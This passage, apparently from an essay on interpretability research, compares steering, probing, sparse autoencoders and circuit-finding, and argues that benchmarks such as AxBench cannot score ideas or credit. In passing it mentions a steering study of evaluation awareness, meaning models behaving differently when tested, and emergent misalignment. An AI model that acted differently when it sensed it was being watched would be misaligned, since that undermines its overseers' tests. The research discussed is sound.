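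For everyday research, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly suggest choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They recommend developing something more complicated only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda praised a steering experiment on evaluation awareness that fits this advice, since steering worked better than more complex methods.

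Testing both lines on the same tasks can also show that neither is needed. Barez and colleagues report that AI agents given tools for reading a model's activations have not clearly investigated it better than agents that see only its inputs and outputs. Similarly, prompting did best in AxBench. Comparing only circuits research and steering research would miss both results, because it takes for granted that one of the two is best.

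Benchmarks work less well for comparing methods with different aims. Researchers judge SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, and circuit-finding methods by how faithfully they account for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues consider how to compare such methods fairly an open problem. A steering benchmark doesn't score explanations of why a vector works. It also starts with a list of concepts, so it can't measure whether a method finds something nobody thought to look for, such as the link between emergent misalignment and villains in ordinary text.

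Ideas are even harder to score. Superposition can't be tested on AxBench, although the idea led researchers to build the SAEs that were. Benchmark scores also don't show where the highest-scoring methods came from. ReFT-r1's high score is good evidence for using it, but dividing the credit still requires tracing its history through representation finetuning and interchange interventions back to Pearl's work.
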